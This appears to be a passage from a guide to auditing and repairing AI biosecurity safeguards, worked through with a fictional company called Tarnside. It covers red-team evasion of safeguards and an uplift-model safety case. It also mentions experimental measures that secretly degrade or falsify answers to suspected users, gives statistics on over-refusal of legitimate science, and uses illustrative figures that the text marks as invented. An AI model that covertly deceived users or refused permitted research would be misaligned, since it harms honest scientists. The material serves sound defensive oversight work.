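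## Finding out whether the answers can be audited

Tarnside now has a scored questionnaire and a map of its control boundaries, but its own staff produced both. An outsider who wants to rely on them has to be able to check an answer without taking anyone's word for it. The methods for this are still immature. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, consulted more than 20 leaders and experts in the field. They ranked frameworks for permitting and auditing what AI agents do as the third most important priority, and protocols for auditing AI companies as the seventh. (Some of the researchers work for firms that sell such services, as they disclose.)

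### Following one answer to the end

An auditor traces an answer to the control it refers to, then to the person who owns that control, the record it leaves, the latest test of whether it works, the date, and the version of the model. If the company can't produce one of these, the auditor can't trace the answer any further.

One of Tarnside's questions is about which capabilities of concern evaluators tested in the current version, and what result would have stopped its release. The answer kept full marks when a colleague looked for evidence, because a test report exists.

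| Link | What the auditor needs | What Tarnside can show for its agent |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | A claim specific enough to be false | "We tested whether it can troubleshoot virology experiments. A score of 60% would have stopped the release, and it scored 41%." |
| Control | Its name in a written procedure | The capability test in the release procedure |
| Owner | One person who accepts responsibility | The head of evaluation, who confirms it |
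| Record | The original results, not a summary | Every question, response and mark |
| Test | A check that the control works | A second evaluator marked 30 responses again and agreed on 28 |
| Date | When each step happened | Stop score set on 2 March, test on 9 March, release on 16 March |
| Model version | The exact version that evaluators tested | "The Tarnside agent" |

The first six links hold, but the last one breaks. Tarnside rents its agent's language model from a supplier, which replaced the model in June but kept the name. The report therefore describes an agent that customers no longer use. The result may still be right, but nobody can tell without repeating the test.

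Suppliers do reuse model names for new versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) introduced new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna in ChatGPT, while the company's coding tool Codex kept the earlier versions under the same names. OpenAI tells the versions apart by month, which is what an auditor needs. On one set of dual-use biology prompts, it classed 91.1% of the July Sol's responses and 94.5% of the August Sol's as "not unsafe". The difference is small, but anyone who had recorded only "GPT-5.6 Sol" wouldn't know which figure applied.

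Tarnside can repair the chain by repeating the test and recording the model version in the report. Until then, the answer should lose its 2 points, which lowers the capability group from 6 to 4 of 8 and the evidence-based total from 23 to 21 of 48, or 44%. The colleague who checked the evidence had confirmed that a document existed but hadn't checked which model it covered.

An auditor should also work in the opposite direction, by picking a day from the usage logs and checking which test, if any, covered the version running that day. This exposes versions that nobody tested. At Tarnside, any day since the June change would reveal one.

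### What to record

The table lists the records that an audit of an AI system is likely to need.

| Record | What it should contain | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and safeguard versions | Identifiers for the model, filters, agent instructions and written policies, with start and end dates | Which test results applied on a given day |
| Access decisions | The applicant, the approved purpose, who approved it, on what evidence and until when | Whether a customer's present use matches the approved one |
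| Agent actions | Each tool call, its result, and the customer who caused it | Who sent a design to the laboratory |
| Flagged requests | The rule or filter involved, what the system did, and a reviewer's verdict | Whether the filter catches misuse or mostly annoys scientists |
| Overrides | Who bypassed a control, why, who agreed, and when it came back on | Whether a temporary exception ever ended |
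| Retention periods | How long the company keeps each kind of record, and a log of deletions | Whether a missing record has expired or never existed |

Written policies are easy to overlook because they don't look like part of the system. *Silent Revision* (2026) studies undisclosed changes to leading AI developers' safety frameworks. If a company can change its framework without telling anyone, the answer "we follow our safety framework" can't be checked unless the respondent names the version.

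Tarnside's largest gap is in agent actions, because its logs leave out the agent's tool calls. Engineers have to log these calls and attach the customer's identity to each one, since the entries would otherwise identify only the agent.

Overrides often happen under pressure. Suppose Tarnside's filter malfunctions one night and blocks every request, so an engineer turns it off to restore service for paying customers. That may be defensible, but if she doesn't record it, the filter could stay off for a month while the questionnaire still lists it as fully in place.

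There is no universal retention period. Privacy law may limit how long a company can keep personal data, and a contract may require it to keep some records longer, so Tarnside needs a lawyer's advice. A practical minimum is the time problems take to surface. Anthropic could trace its earliest incident back to April because it still had the records in late July. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have missed it. Tarnside could delete routine messages after some months but keep its version history for as long as it sells the product.

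#### Making the log hard to rewrite

A log is weak evidence if the company can quietly edit it. *Biosecure-LLM Framework*, a 2026 conference paper by Palmer, Potter and colleagues, proposes a kind of firewall around language models with a log that only accepts additions. Whenever the firewall intervenes, it records the model and policy versions in use, the rules that were triggered, the output it changed or suppressed, and a hash of the prompt and its context. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text, and changing a single character produces a different one.

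The log uses a structure called a Merkle tree, which works as follows:

1. The software computes a hash of every entry.
2. It combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until one hash remains.
3. The operator signs this final hash and publishes it at regular intervals.
4. When an auditor asks about an entry, the operator supplies it with the neighbouring hashes on its path to the top. The auditor recomputes the final hash and compares it with the published one.

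For a log of *n* entries, the path contains about log₂ *n* hashes, so an auditor can check one entry among a million with about 20 hashes, without seeing the other entries. If anyone has altered an old entry, the final hash no longer matches.

This shows only that an entry has not changed since publication, not that it was true or that the system recorded everything. Tarnside's log omits the agent's tool calls, and a tamper-evident copy would omit them too. Hashing also may not keep a customer's question secret. Unless the software adds a secret random value before hashing, somebody who suspects that a customer asked about a particular protein can hash the likely question and look for a match.

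### Privacy, trade secrets and hazardous information

Good records also create a conflict between auditing the answers and protecting sensitive information. Tarnside's logs contain the names of its customers' scientists, designs for unpatented drugs and, among the flagged requests, possibly ideas for misuse. Auditors have no right to see some of this information, and some of it shouldn't circulate at all.

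The privacy problem is the easiest to reduce. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used de-identified conversations to estimate how often safety-relevant behaviour would occur. Data without names are enough to estimate a rate, but an auditor tracing a design to a customer needs some link between them. Tarnside can give each customer a code and keep the list of names elsewhere. The auditor then follows the code through the logs and asks for the name only if something looks wrong.

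Developers need to redact trade secrets and hazardous details, and should sometimes include a statement from somebody who has seen the original. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, lets a developer omit sensitive details from a public report without losing credit. The developer must show the details to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and include that party's attestation. The standard's example of a redacted test question removes the pathogen and the laboratory steps but keeps the structure of the task and the approximate length of what is missing, so a reader can still judge how demanding the task was.

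Redaction also makes it easy to hide bad results. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, lets developers see its reports before publication and identify confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. To decide which hazardous biology to redact, SecureBio relies on the refusal topics in *BioTIER*, on consultation with academics, civil society and governments, or on both. It also states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. Tarnside could adopt this last rule immediately, since it adds only one sentence to each report.

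Readers of a third-party attestation have to trust the third party instead of the company, so they need to know what the third party did. A company could truthfully write "An independent expert has reviewed our tests" even if the expert only spent an hour looking at a slide deck. A useful attestation lists the documents and versions the expert saw, the question she answered and the date. External reviewers with unredacted access can check much more, but the public still has to rely on what those reviewers are willing to sign.

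### Do a model's refusals count as compliance?

Asked how it prevents biological misuse, an AI company may well reply that its model refuses dangerous requests. Palmer and colleagues argue that refusals do not meet an institution's compliance needs. Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. An institution has to show that it applied specific rules, such as official lists of controlled organisms and materials.
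2. A model refuses because of patterns it learned in training, which are not tied to any such list.
3. Refusals can vary from one attempt to the next, and the explanation that the model gives is more generated text rather than a record of the cause.
4. An auditor therefore cannot trace a refusal to a rule, and the institution has no evidence that it complied.

They conclude that a separate policy engine should make these decisions and log the rule behind each one. They also want an independent body, rather than the model's developer, to control the engine.

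Measurements of refusals support part of the argument. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts in *BioTIER* and answered 99% of the safe ones. The best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts, with help from filters outside the model. OpenAI's own figure is much higher, with 94.3% of the July version's responses to the company's "severe" biology prompts classed as not unsafe. The two results may be compatible, because the prompts were different, the model versions may have been too, and a model can respond harmlessly without refusing. But the claim "our model refuses dangerous requests" is too vague to audit, and neither percentage shows whether the model followed a particular control list.

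A sharper test is OpenAI's life science model, which the company deliberately trained not to refuse sophisticated biology queries, according to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). The primary safeguard is vetted access, though the model still refuses malicious requests that would help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI does not automatically block the model's output in real time, but it monitors use and can restrict or revoke access.

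GPT-Rosalind matches the problem Palmer and colleagues describe more closely than the solution they propose. Refusals are a crude tool when a vaccine researcher and an attacker can ask the same question. A decision about access gives an auditor more to examine, such as the applicant's mission, intended use and governance. But OpenAI set up this arrangement itself, without an independent policy body, and its access decisions also consider the purpose of the work, which a list of organisms can't capture. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is closer to OpenAI's approach. It recommends adding compensating oversight wherever developers relax a model's restrictions for vetted researchers. The report also recommends judging safeguards separately for each major deployment, because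 a developer may offer the same model with different safeguards.

The proposed firewall has some of the weaknesses it is meant to fix. It would estimate whether a request resembles permitted ones and score how exploitable an answer is. The log could show that a score exceeded the limit, but an auditor might still not learn why the score was high. Palmer and colleagues also expect identical requests to trigger identical interventions whichever model is behind the firewall. This could hold for the check on incoming requests, but the check on answers will vary because different models write different answers. Palmer and colleagues describe how to test the design but report no results, so its error rate is unknown.

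Lists also have limits, and Palmer and colleagues would not block a request merely because it mentions a listed organism. The fact that the software can be separated does not show who should run it. The case for an independent body depends on conflicts of interest inside AI companies, which are real but need a separate argument.

A company can log each refusal with the request and the model version, which provides some evidence, but the log can't show the rule behind the refusal. Tarnside should therefore list refusals as a safeguard and use other evidence to prove compliance. For orders to the laboratory, it can compare each design with its list of prohibited sequences, then record the version of the list, the result and the person who approved any exception.

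### STREAM, a standard for reporting tests

Published test results often have the same gaps as Tarnside's report. Leading developers describe their tests in model reports or system cards, but these may omit how many questions a test contained or how human experts did on it. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM to fix this, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and has 28 criteria in six categories.

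| Category | Criteria | Examples of what a report should include |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The misuse that the test informs, and a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, the answer format and the graders' qualifications |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, active safeguards, and efforts to bring out its full ability |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or maximum scores, with their uncertainty |
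| Baseline performance | 5 | Human experts' scores, or a reason for having none |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The evidence that would have changed the conclusion |

Each criterion has a minimum level, worth half a point, and a full-credit level, worth one. For the model version, the minimum is to state which versions evaluators tested, whether any was identical to the released one, and whether the tested versions had all, some or almost none of their safeguards. If evaluators tested only other versions, full credit also requires an estimate of how those versions' abilities differ from the released model's. Tarnside's report would score zero here, but one more sentence, written in March when the tested and released versions were the same, would have earned it the full point.

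Only information in the report itself counts. If a benchmark's paper includes experts' scores, the developer has to repeat them in the report. Otherwise, a reader might have to gather the evidence for a single claim from several documents.

STREAM measures how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a developer could score well by fully describing a poor test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes another reporting scheme, uses the term "safetywashing" for the risk that developers will present a high completeness score as proof of a rigorous evaluation. Once a report scores well on STREAM, Tarnside should start examining the test itself.

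#### Three model reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to three of the most detailed model reports of the time, those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three were published before STREAM, so the developers could not have written them to fit it.

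Two of the three researchers independently rated most of the evaluations and wrote down their reasons. All three then met and settled disagreements by consensus where possible and by majority vote in a few cases. Only one rated the Gemini report at first, for lack of time, but all three discussed it afterwards. They also sent their judgements to the companies and considered any objections. The procedure was careful, but all three had helped write STREAM, and people who know the standard less well might agree less often.

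They counted 23 criteria, probably because some of the 28 are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. At least one report met 16 of the 23 at least partly, and eight of them fully. No report met the other seven. The count of 16 flatters the industry, because it combines the best parts of all three documents. Individual evaluations did worse:

| Model report | Criteria met at least partly |
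|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 that applied to one test of laboratory protocols, 8 of 22 for a set of long-form biorisk questions |
| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 for any evaluation |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 for any evaluation |

None of the reports included a sample question, full details of how evaluators tried to bring out the model's abilities, or concrete conditions that would have overturned the conclusion. Security concerns may explain some of these omissions, but other gaps would have been easy to fill. For a virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but not the experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but not confidence intervals.

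Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether its abilities had become worrying. When Reed and colleagues added published results for human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. The comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

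#### How an answer format hid an improvement

On SecureBio's virology test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory experiments, o3 scored higher than its predecessor, o1, in one format but not in another. OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question, and both models scored 59%. SecureBio later tested them with its recommended format, in which a model has to identify every correct statement, and o1 scored 35% while o3 scored 44%.

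Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling at 59%. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has also found that most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk saturate quickly. The harder format separates similar models better because a model must judge every statement in a question correctly. Suppose each question has five statements and a model judges each one correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole question right is *q*⁵, which is 35% when *q* = 0.81 and 44% when *q* = 0.85. A difference of four percentage points per statement becomes nine per question. The real questions don't fit these assumptions exactly, but the format still magnifies small differences in the same way.

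OpenAI disclosed that it had used the single-answer format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report, so the choice was not improper. But a reader who saw 59% twice could reasonably have concluded that the newer model was no more capable at this task. Both models are now long out of date, and their scores are useful only as a warning about the method.

#### Reports from 2026

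No one appears to have published a STREAM score for a 2026 model report. The August update on GPT-5.6 suggests some progress on the criteria. OpenAI now uses the multiple-response format for the virology test and gives the number of questions (350), the size of the expert group (36 virologists), their average score (22.1%) and the score that would indicate a concerning ability (31%). Both new models scored above that threshold. For a separate test on which models sometimes refused to answer, OpenAI also reports the score with every refusal counted as correct, so that refusals can't hide ability.

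OpenAI also comes closer to stating what would have changed its conclusion. It uses three tests for its highest level of biological risk and decides by majority. After the models stayed below the thresholds on two of the tests, it skipped the third because the result could no longer change the decision. An auditor who disagrees with this rule can still follow the reasoning. But the update includes no sample question, and it describes mostly in general terms how evaluators brought out the models' abilities. Two raters with the full rubric might judge some of these points differently.

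Two thresholds for concern changed between the card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, published in June, and the August update, but this is visible only when the documents are compared. In a test where a model has to pick out the protein that binds to its target, the threshold fell from 50% correct to 30%, which is more cautious. In a DNA design test, it rose from winning 80% of comparisons with a standard design method to winning 90%, which is less cautious. OpenAI attributes the August figures to a survey of 20 experts and its own specialists' judgement, but does not mention the earlier figures in the update. OpenAI may have explained the changes elsewhere, and the models were below the thresholds in any case. But an auditor who sees only "below threshold" in both answers would assume that the threshold had stayed the same. Tarnside should record its own stop score with a version number and a date,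 as it does for the model.

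## Turning gaps into engineering work

Tarnside's questionnaire, map and audit have produced a list of complaints such as "monitoring is weak" and "nobody owns the laboratory check". An engineer can't do much with either of them. The company can turn each gap into a job that somebody is able to finish by working through six steps:

1. State the gap as a requirement that the system does not meet.
2. Look for published guidance on that kind of requirement.
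3. Choose a repair, and decide what to restrict until it is ready.
4. Name one owner and a date.
5. Define the test that will close the gap, including the result that counts as a pass.
6. Make the repair, run the test, and run it again whenever the system changes.

As with the scoring floor, Tarnside should set the pass mark before the work starts. Someone other than the engineer who makes the repair should run the test. The test should also include legitimate requests that must still go through, since an agent that refuses everything would pass a test containing only forbidden requests. If the code is finished but nobody has run the test, the gap is still open.

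### Stating what a safeguard must do

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives developers five steps for assessing safeguards against misuse. The institute is a government body that tests leading AI models.

The first step is to state the requirement, which a company can often derive from a policy it already has. In the institute's example, a rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks with a model becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent them from doing so, which moves the duty from the user to the developer. The institute also recommends that the company name the attackers it has in mind and state its assumptions. Tarnside's first requirement might read, "No design can reach the laboratory unless a named biologist has approved it as safe to make, even if a paying customer deliberately misleads the agent." The last clause matters because a fix that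 stops careless customers may not stop dishonest ones.

The next step is a plan that lists the safeguards. Access safeguards keep attackers out of the system, system safeguards prevent people who are already in from making it behave harmfully, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working. Tarnside has an identity check for access and a filter for the system, but no maintenance safeguards, which allowed its supplier to replace the agent's language model in June without anyone repeating the capability test.

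The third step is to collect evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, for example from red-teaming, fixed sets of test requests or automated attacks. The institute wants outsiders either to gather some of this evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered. The fourth is to plan regular reassessments, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough and writes down why. The institute sees value in showing this justification to outside critics and publishing it, with redactions where necessary.

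The principles come with a template of concrete questions, which is probably the closest thing to a ready-made questionnaire about misuse safeguards. A company with a chatbot or an agent would do well to start from it. But the principles don't cover protecting the model from theft, so Tarnside needs other guidance on securing its weights.

### Which repairs exist for which systems

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts the available measures into five families and notes which of them developers use on biological AI tools.

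| Family | What it does | Language models | Biological AI tools | A known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | Keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model or removes it later | Common | Increasingly common, mainly as filtering of training data | Filtering can also remove useful biology, and later training may restore what developers removed |
| Behavioural alignment | Trains the model to refuse harmful requests | Common | Only theorised | The training changes behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place |
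| Detection and intervention | Monitors requests and answers, and blocks some of them | Common | Only theorised | It can miss misuse that no single message reveals, and it blocks some honest scientists |
| Access control | Decides who may use what | Widely used | Widely used | Identities can be stolen, and checks may exclude legitimate users |
| Support for the wider ecosystem | Helps others, such as DNA suppliers, to stop misuse | Not rated | Not rated | In mid-2025 no law obliged DNA suppliers to screen orders, and some did not |

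The table shows why it is hard to filter the protein model's output, which is what an engineer asked to make the model safer will probably suggest. A reviewer can read a chatbot's answer and judge whether it is dangerous, but a protein-design model produces a string of letters that stand for amino acids. According to the Frontier Model Forum, behavioural alignment remains theoretical for these tools because it is difficult to define a dangerous output.

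The taxonomy is more than a year old, and the field has changed since. Chan and colleagues list the screening of generated sequences among the measures that developers have tried on AI models. They also mention locking a model's weights, which is meant to make it harder for further training to restore dangerous abilities. Some measures that were theoretical in 2025 may therefore be in trials by now, but Tarnside cannot yet rely on them to close its gaps.

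Two of the experimental measures are a bad fit for a company that sells to scientists. One trains a model on plausible but false information about dangerous procedures, and the other slows or degrades answers to users who seem suspicious, without telling them. The Forum warns that both could mislead legitimate researchers. If Tarnside's system wrongly suspected a vaccine developer, the developer might spend months on a design that the company had secretly spoiled.

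The Forum recommends several layers of imperfect safeguards that fail independently. If each of two checks misses 10% of dangerous designs and their failures are unrelated, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If both compare designs with the same list of prohibited sequences, they will miss the same designs, and the second check adds almost nothing. Tarnside's check and the laboratory's check should therefore use different methods. For example, one could use a list and the other a biologist's judgement of why the customer wants the protein.

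### Matching access to the tool

Access control is the only family that developers already use widely for biological tools, and NTI's framework for managed access gives the most detailed guidance on it. The level of control depends on how risky the tool is and how much of it the user gets. The API column is one step more lenient because a developer keeps control of a tool behind an API but not of downloaded weights.

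| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A broad model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A narrow tool for designing a virus commonly used in gene therapy | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
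| 4, high | A model trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | The same, with a specific project that requires the tool | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

Each check on users adds to the one before it. For an "identifiable, legitimate user", the developer confirms an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. To accept a reason for access, the developer also speaks to the user or checks a government document, and looks for signs that the user belongs to the scientific community, such as publications. A specific project also requires proof, such as a grant document or confirmation from a colleague at the same institution who knows the plans.

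Developers find a tool's level by comparing the tool with misuse scenarios for eight types of tool and considering three factors that may raise the level: new experimental data, designs unlike anything in nature, and the ability to work across many organisms. Tarnside's model resembles the level 2 example, but its contract laboratory has made and tested many of the designs, so level 3 seems right. Tarnside already checks its customers' identities, but level 3 also requires it to check that customers belong to a real institution.

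NTI developed the framework from a workshop and interviews with developers, funders and other experts. The framework rests on their informed judgement, and nobody has measured how much misuse such checks prevent. Interviewees also worried that proofs of legitimacy unfairly favour well-known institutions over new or poorly funded ones, particularly in the Global South. Tarnside should let small laboratories prove their legitimacy in another way, such as a video call, and record whom it turns down.

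### An unfinished American guide

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), or AI 800-1, contains draft voluntary guidelines with seven objectives for developers: to identify the risk of misuse, plan how to manage it, protect the model from unauthorised access, measure the risk, reduce it before release, monitor and respond to misuse afterwards, and disclose what they do. One appendix applies the guidelines to chemical and biological misuse.

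NIST's guidelines are mainly for companies that train large general-purpose models. Tarnside rents its agent's language model, and NIST advises companies in that position to concentrate on reducing risk before release and on monitoring. The guidelines probably don't apply to the protein model, because they cover models with at least tens of billions of parameters and exclude smaller ones built for a single field. They also exclude accidents. But their third objective, on unauthorised access, covers protection against theft, which the AI Security Institute's principles omit, and Tarnside can apply it to any model.

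No final version of NIST AI 800-1 seems to exist. NIST published a first draft in July 2024 and says it revised the draft after comments from more than 70 experts. Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in an online tracker of regulation, lists NIST as processing the consultation since that date. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a paper on testing whether models help with weapons, still cited the second draft in July 2026. Tarnside can use the draft as a source of ideas, but it shouldn't tell customers that it "complies with NIST AI 800-1".

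### Tarnside's gap register

A gap register is a table that connects each question with the work it led to. Tarnside's has five rows to begin with.

| Question | Gap, as an unmet requirement | Guidance | Repair | Test that closes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a design is safe to make? | Every order needs a biologist's approval, but the laboratory accepts orders from the agent's account without one | NTI on tools connected to laboratories, Frontier Model Forum on automated laboratories | A named biologist checks for hazards, and the laboratory's system rejects orders without her approval code | Submit a harmless design that both firms treat as prohibited, by every known route. All attempts fail, and an approved order goes through |
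| Whose permissions apply when the agent calls a tool? | Customers may get only what their contract allows, but the agent has full rights | NTI on access levels, Frontier Model Forum on language models' access to biological tools | The agent passes on the customer's own permissions | A test account with limited rights fails to get a harmless design outside its limits, and one with the right permissions succeeds |
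| Can a reviewer trace each tool call to a customer? | Staff must be able to spot misuse by the agent's users, but the logs omit tool calls | NIST on monitoring, AI Security Institute on maintenance safeguards | Log each call with a customer code, and add alerts | A colleague plants 20 harmless test patterns without warning. The security team finds all 20 and identifies the accounts within a day |
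| Which capabilities did evaluators test in the current version? | Every version on sale needs a test, but the current one has none | AI Security Institute on regular reassessment | Repeat the test, and block new versions until they have been through it | The new report names the exact version, and a trial attempt to switch versions without a test fails |
| Can the company account for every copy of the weights? | Only six engineers may have access, but the cloud host keeps backups that nobody has asked about | NIST on unauthorised access | Obtain a list, delete old backups and encrypt the rest with a key that only Tarnside holds | The list matches the host's records, and the host's own staff cannot open a backup |

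#### Which gap comes first

Tarnside scores each gap from 1 to 3 for consequence (how bad the result could be) and from 1 to 3 for exposure (how many people could cause it and how easily), then multiplies the two scores. The product is crude and useful only for ranking the gaps.

| Gap | Consequence | Exposure | Product | Owner | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-over to the laboratory | 3 | 3 | 9 | Manager of the laboratory contract | 30 |
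| Agent's permissions | 2 | 3 | 6 | Head of the agent team | 10 |
| Missing tool calls | 2 | 3 | 6 | Head of security | 15 |
| Outdated capability test | 2 | 2 | 4 | Head of evaluation | 3 |
| Backups of the weights | 3 | 1 | 3 | Cloud engineer | 1 |

The hand-over comes first because it can turn a file into a physical protein, and any customer who can write to the agent might trigger it. A stolen copy of the weights would also be serious, since nobody could recall it, but only a few employees of the cloud host could take one. The second and third rows tie, and Tarnside puts permissions ahead of logging because fixing permissions prevents misuse, while a better log only reveals it.

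Doing the easiest work first would reverse most of this. If one small team took the rows from quickest to slowest, it could report after four days that it had closed two of the five gaps, or 40%. But it wouldn't start on the laboratory until day 30 or finish before day 59. That repair takes 30 days, most of them spent waiting for the laboratory's lawyers and engineers, so the team could have started it on the first day and done much of the other work in the meantime. The team could still email the cloud host on the first morning, as long as nobody presents that as progress on the main problem.

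Some gaps need a temporary fix until they can be repaired. Tarnside can close the agent's forgotten account on the laboratory's ordering system within minutes, and staff can send approved orders by hand for a few weeks. The row remains open because neither firm checks for hazards yet.

### Measuring a repair, and what it costs

The outdated capability test accounts for only 4 points, but it is a serious gap. When Tarnside's evaluators repeat the test, the supplier's new language model scores 63%, above the 60% that would have stopped the release in March. Tarnside suspends the agent and adds a second filter that examines its answers. Tarnside then has to find out whether the filter works and how many honest customers it will inconvenience.

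SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test that covers both questions. Fifteen specialists with doctoral-level expertise wrote 542 prompts by hand and approved them by consensus over three rounds. The prompts fall into three sets:

- 249 concern the most dangerous information, which a model should refuse to give anyone.
- 149 concern legitimate research that people could misuse. A model should refuse these for the general public but answer them for verified researchers.
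- 144 are harmless, though some come close to the boundary, and a model should always answer them.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another AI model, whose developers used a majority vote of three language models to decide whether each response was a refusal. Responses with only general background or safer alternatives also counted as refusals. Beam refused 64.6% of the prompts in the first two sets and came second among 13 models, but this was well below the best models, which refuse 90% or more.

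The figures below are invented. They show what Tarnside might find.

| Set | Old filter | With the second filter |
|---|---|---|
| Most dangerous: refused | 145 of 249 (58%) | 229 of 249 (92%) |
| Open to misuse: refused | 74 of 149 (50%) | 109 of 149 (73%) |
| Harmless: answered | 143 of 144 (99%) | 137 of 144 (95%) |

The second filter raises refusals of prompts in the first two sets from 55% to 85%, and refuses only six more harmless questions. If customers send the agent 10,000 requests a month, five of them dangerous, and the filters perform as they did in the test, the second filter would stop one or two more dangerous requests each month and refuse over 400 additional legitimate ones. Stopping the dangerous requests may well justify those refusals, but scientists who can't get answers will complain or go to a competitor with weaker safeguards.

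The filter could wrongly refuse more or fewer requests in real use than in the test. Ordinary questions are often further from the boundary than the benign test prompts, so it may refuse fewer of them. But many of Tarnside's customers are researchers, and each of the 109 refusals in the middle row would be a mistake if the request came from a researcher Tarnside had verified. Tarnside should set the filter separately for verified researchers and other customers, and have a person review disputed refusals.

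Strict safeguards don't have to block this many harmless questions. SecureBio found that models with the highest refusal scores did somewhat worse on harmless questions, but most of the questions they wrongly refused were borderline. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro improved by almost 30% on the dangerous prompts within three months without answering fewer harmless ones. Tarnside's evaluators should therefore read the seven refused questions before they loosen the filter. If all seven concern the same topic, clearer rules for that topic may be enough.

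During the same three months, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 got worse on the dangerous prompts, while Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. Tarnside should therefore repeat the test every month and after every change its supplier announces. It also needs a separate test of how well the agent resists people who try to trick it, because SecureBio still lists this as a planned addition.

### From test results to a release decision

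To decide whether to bring the agent back, Tarnside needs an argument that connects its refusal score of 85% to the risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer might make one. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with one broad claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them.

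The broad claim is that an AI assistant with safeguards adds no more than a chosen amount of risk, T. The case is meant for a model that has already shown dangerous capabilities, as Tarnside's agent now has, so the developer can't argue that the model is too weak to help.

The evidence comes from a red team. Experts in the threat write a set of harmful requests, and the red team tries to get them answered despite the safeguards. The developer records how much time this takes and grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). It tests account bans separately. The red team keeps its accounts, but whenever the system would have banned an account, the developer adds the time a real user would need to replace it.

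#### The uplift model

The uplift model turns this time into an estimate of risk. For each situation, Clymer and colleagues calculate

*R* = *a* · *D* · ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the expected damage from a success, *f*(*t*) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who invests time *t*. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

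Safeguards enter through the time. Without them, a novice who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r*/*Q* days for *r* requests. With them, he also needs *E*(*r*) days to get around the safeguards, so he reaches the same chance of success later:

*p*(with safeguards, after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days) = *p*(without safeguards, after *r*/*Q* days)

Suppose novices make ten attempts a year, and anyone who persists to the end has a 1% chance of success. Suppose also that with an unrestricted assistant they need 500 requests, which take 50 days at 10 a day, and that the safeguards add 70 days.

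| Situation | Days needed | Novices who persist that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 5% | 10 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.005 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 50 | 40% | 10 × 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.040 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 120 | 10% | 10 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.010 |

Without safeguards, the assistant adds 0.035 expected successes a year. With them, it adds 0.005. If the developer accepts no more than 0.01, it can release the assistant. Suppose a new trick cuts the delay from 70 days to 10, and 30% of novices would persist for the resulting 60 days. The assistant would then add 0.025, and the developer would have to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

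The result is only as reliable as the guesses that go into it, and nobody has good data on how long would-be attackers would persist. If 20% of novices rather than 10% would persist for 120 days, the assistant would add 0.015 and fail, even with the same red-team results. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally better than no model.

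#### The assumptions it needs

The uplift model makes six assumptions:

1. Novices can succeed only by spending at least two weeks on an attempt.
2. The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
3. Attempts are independent of one another.
4. The assistant affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
5. Novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards.
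6. They make a fixed number of requests a day and would gain little from making more.

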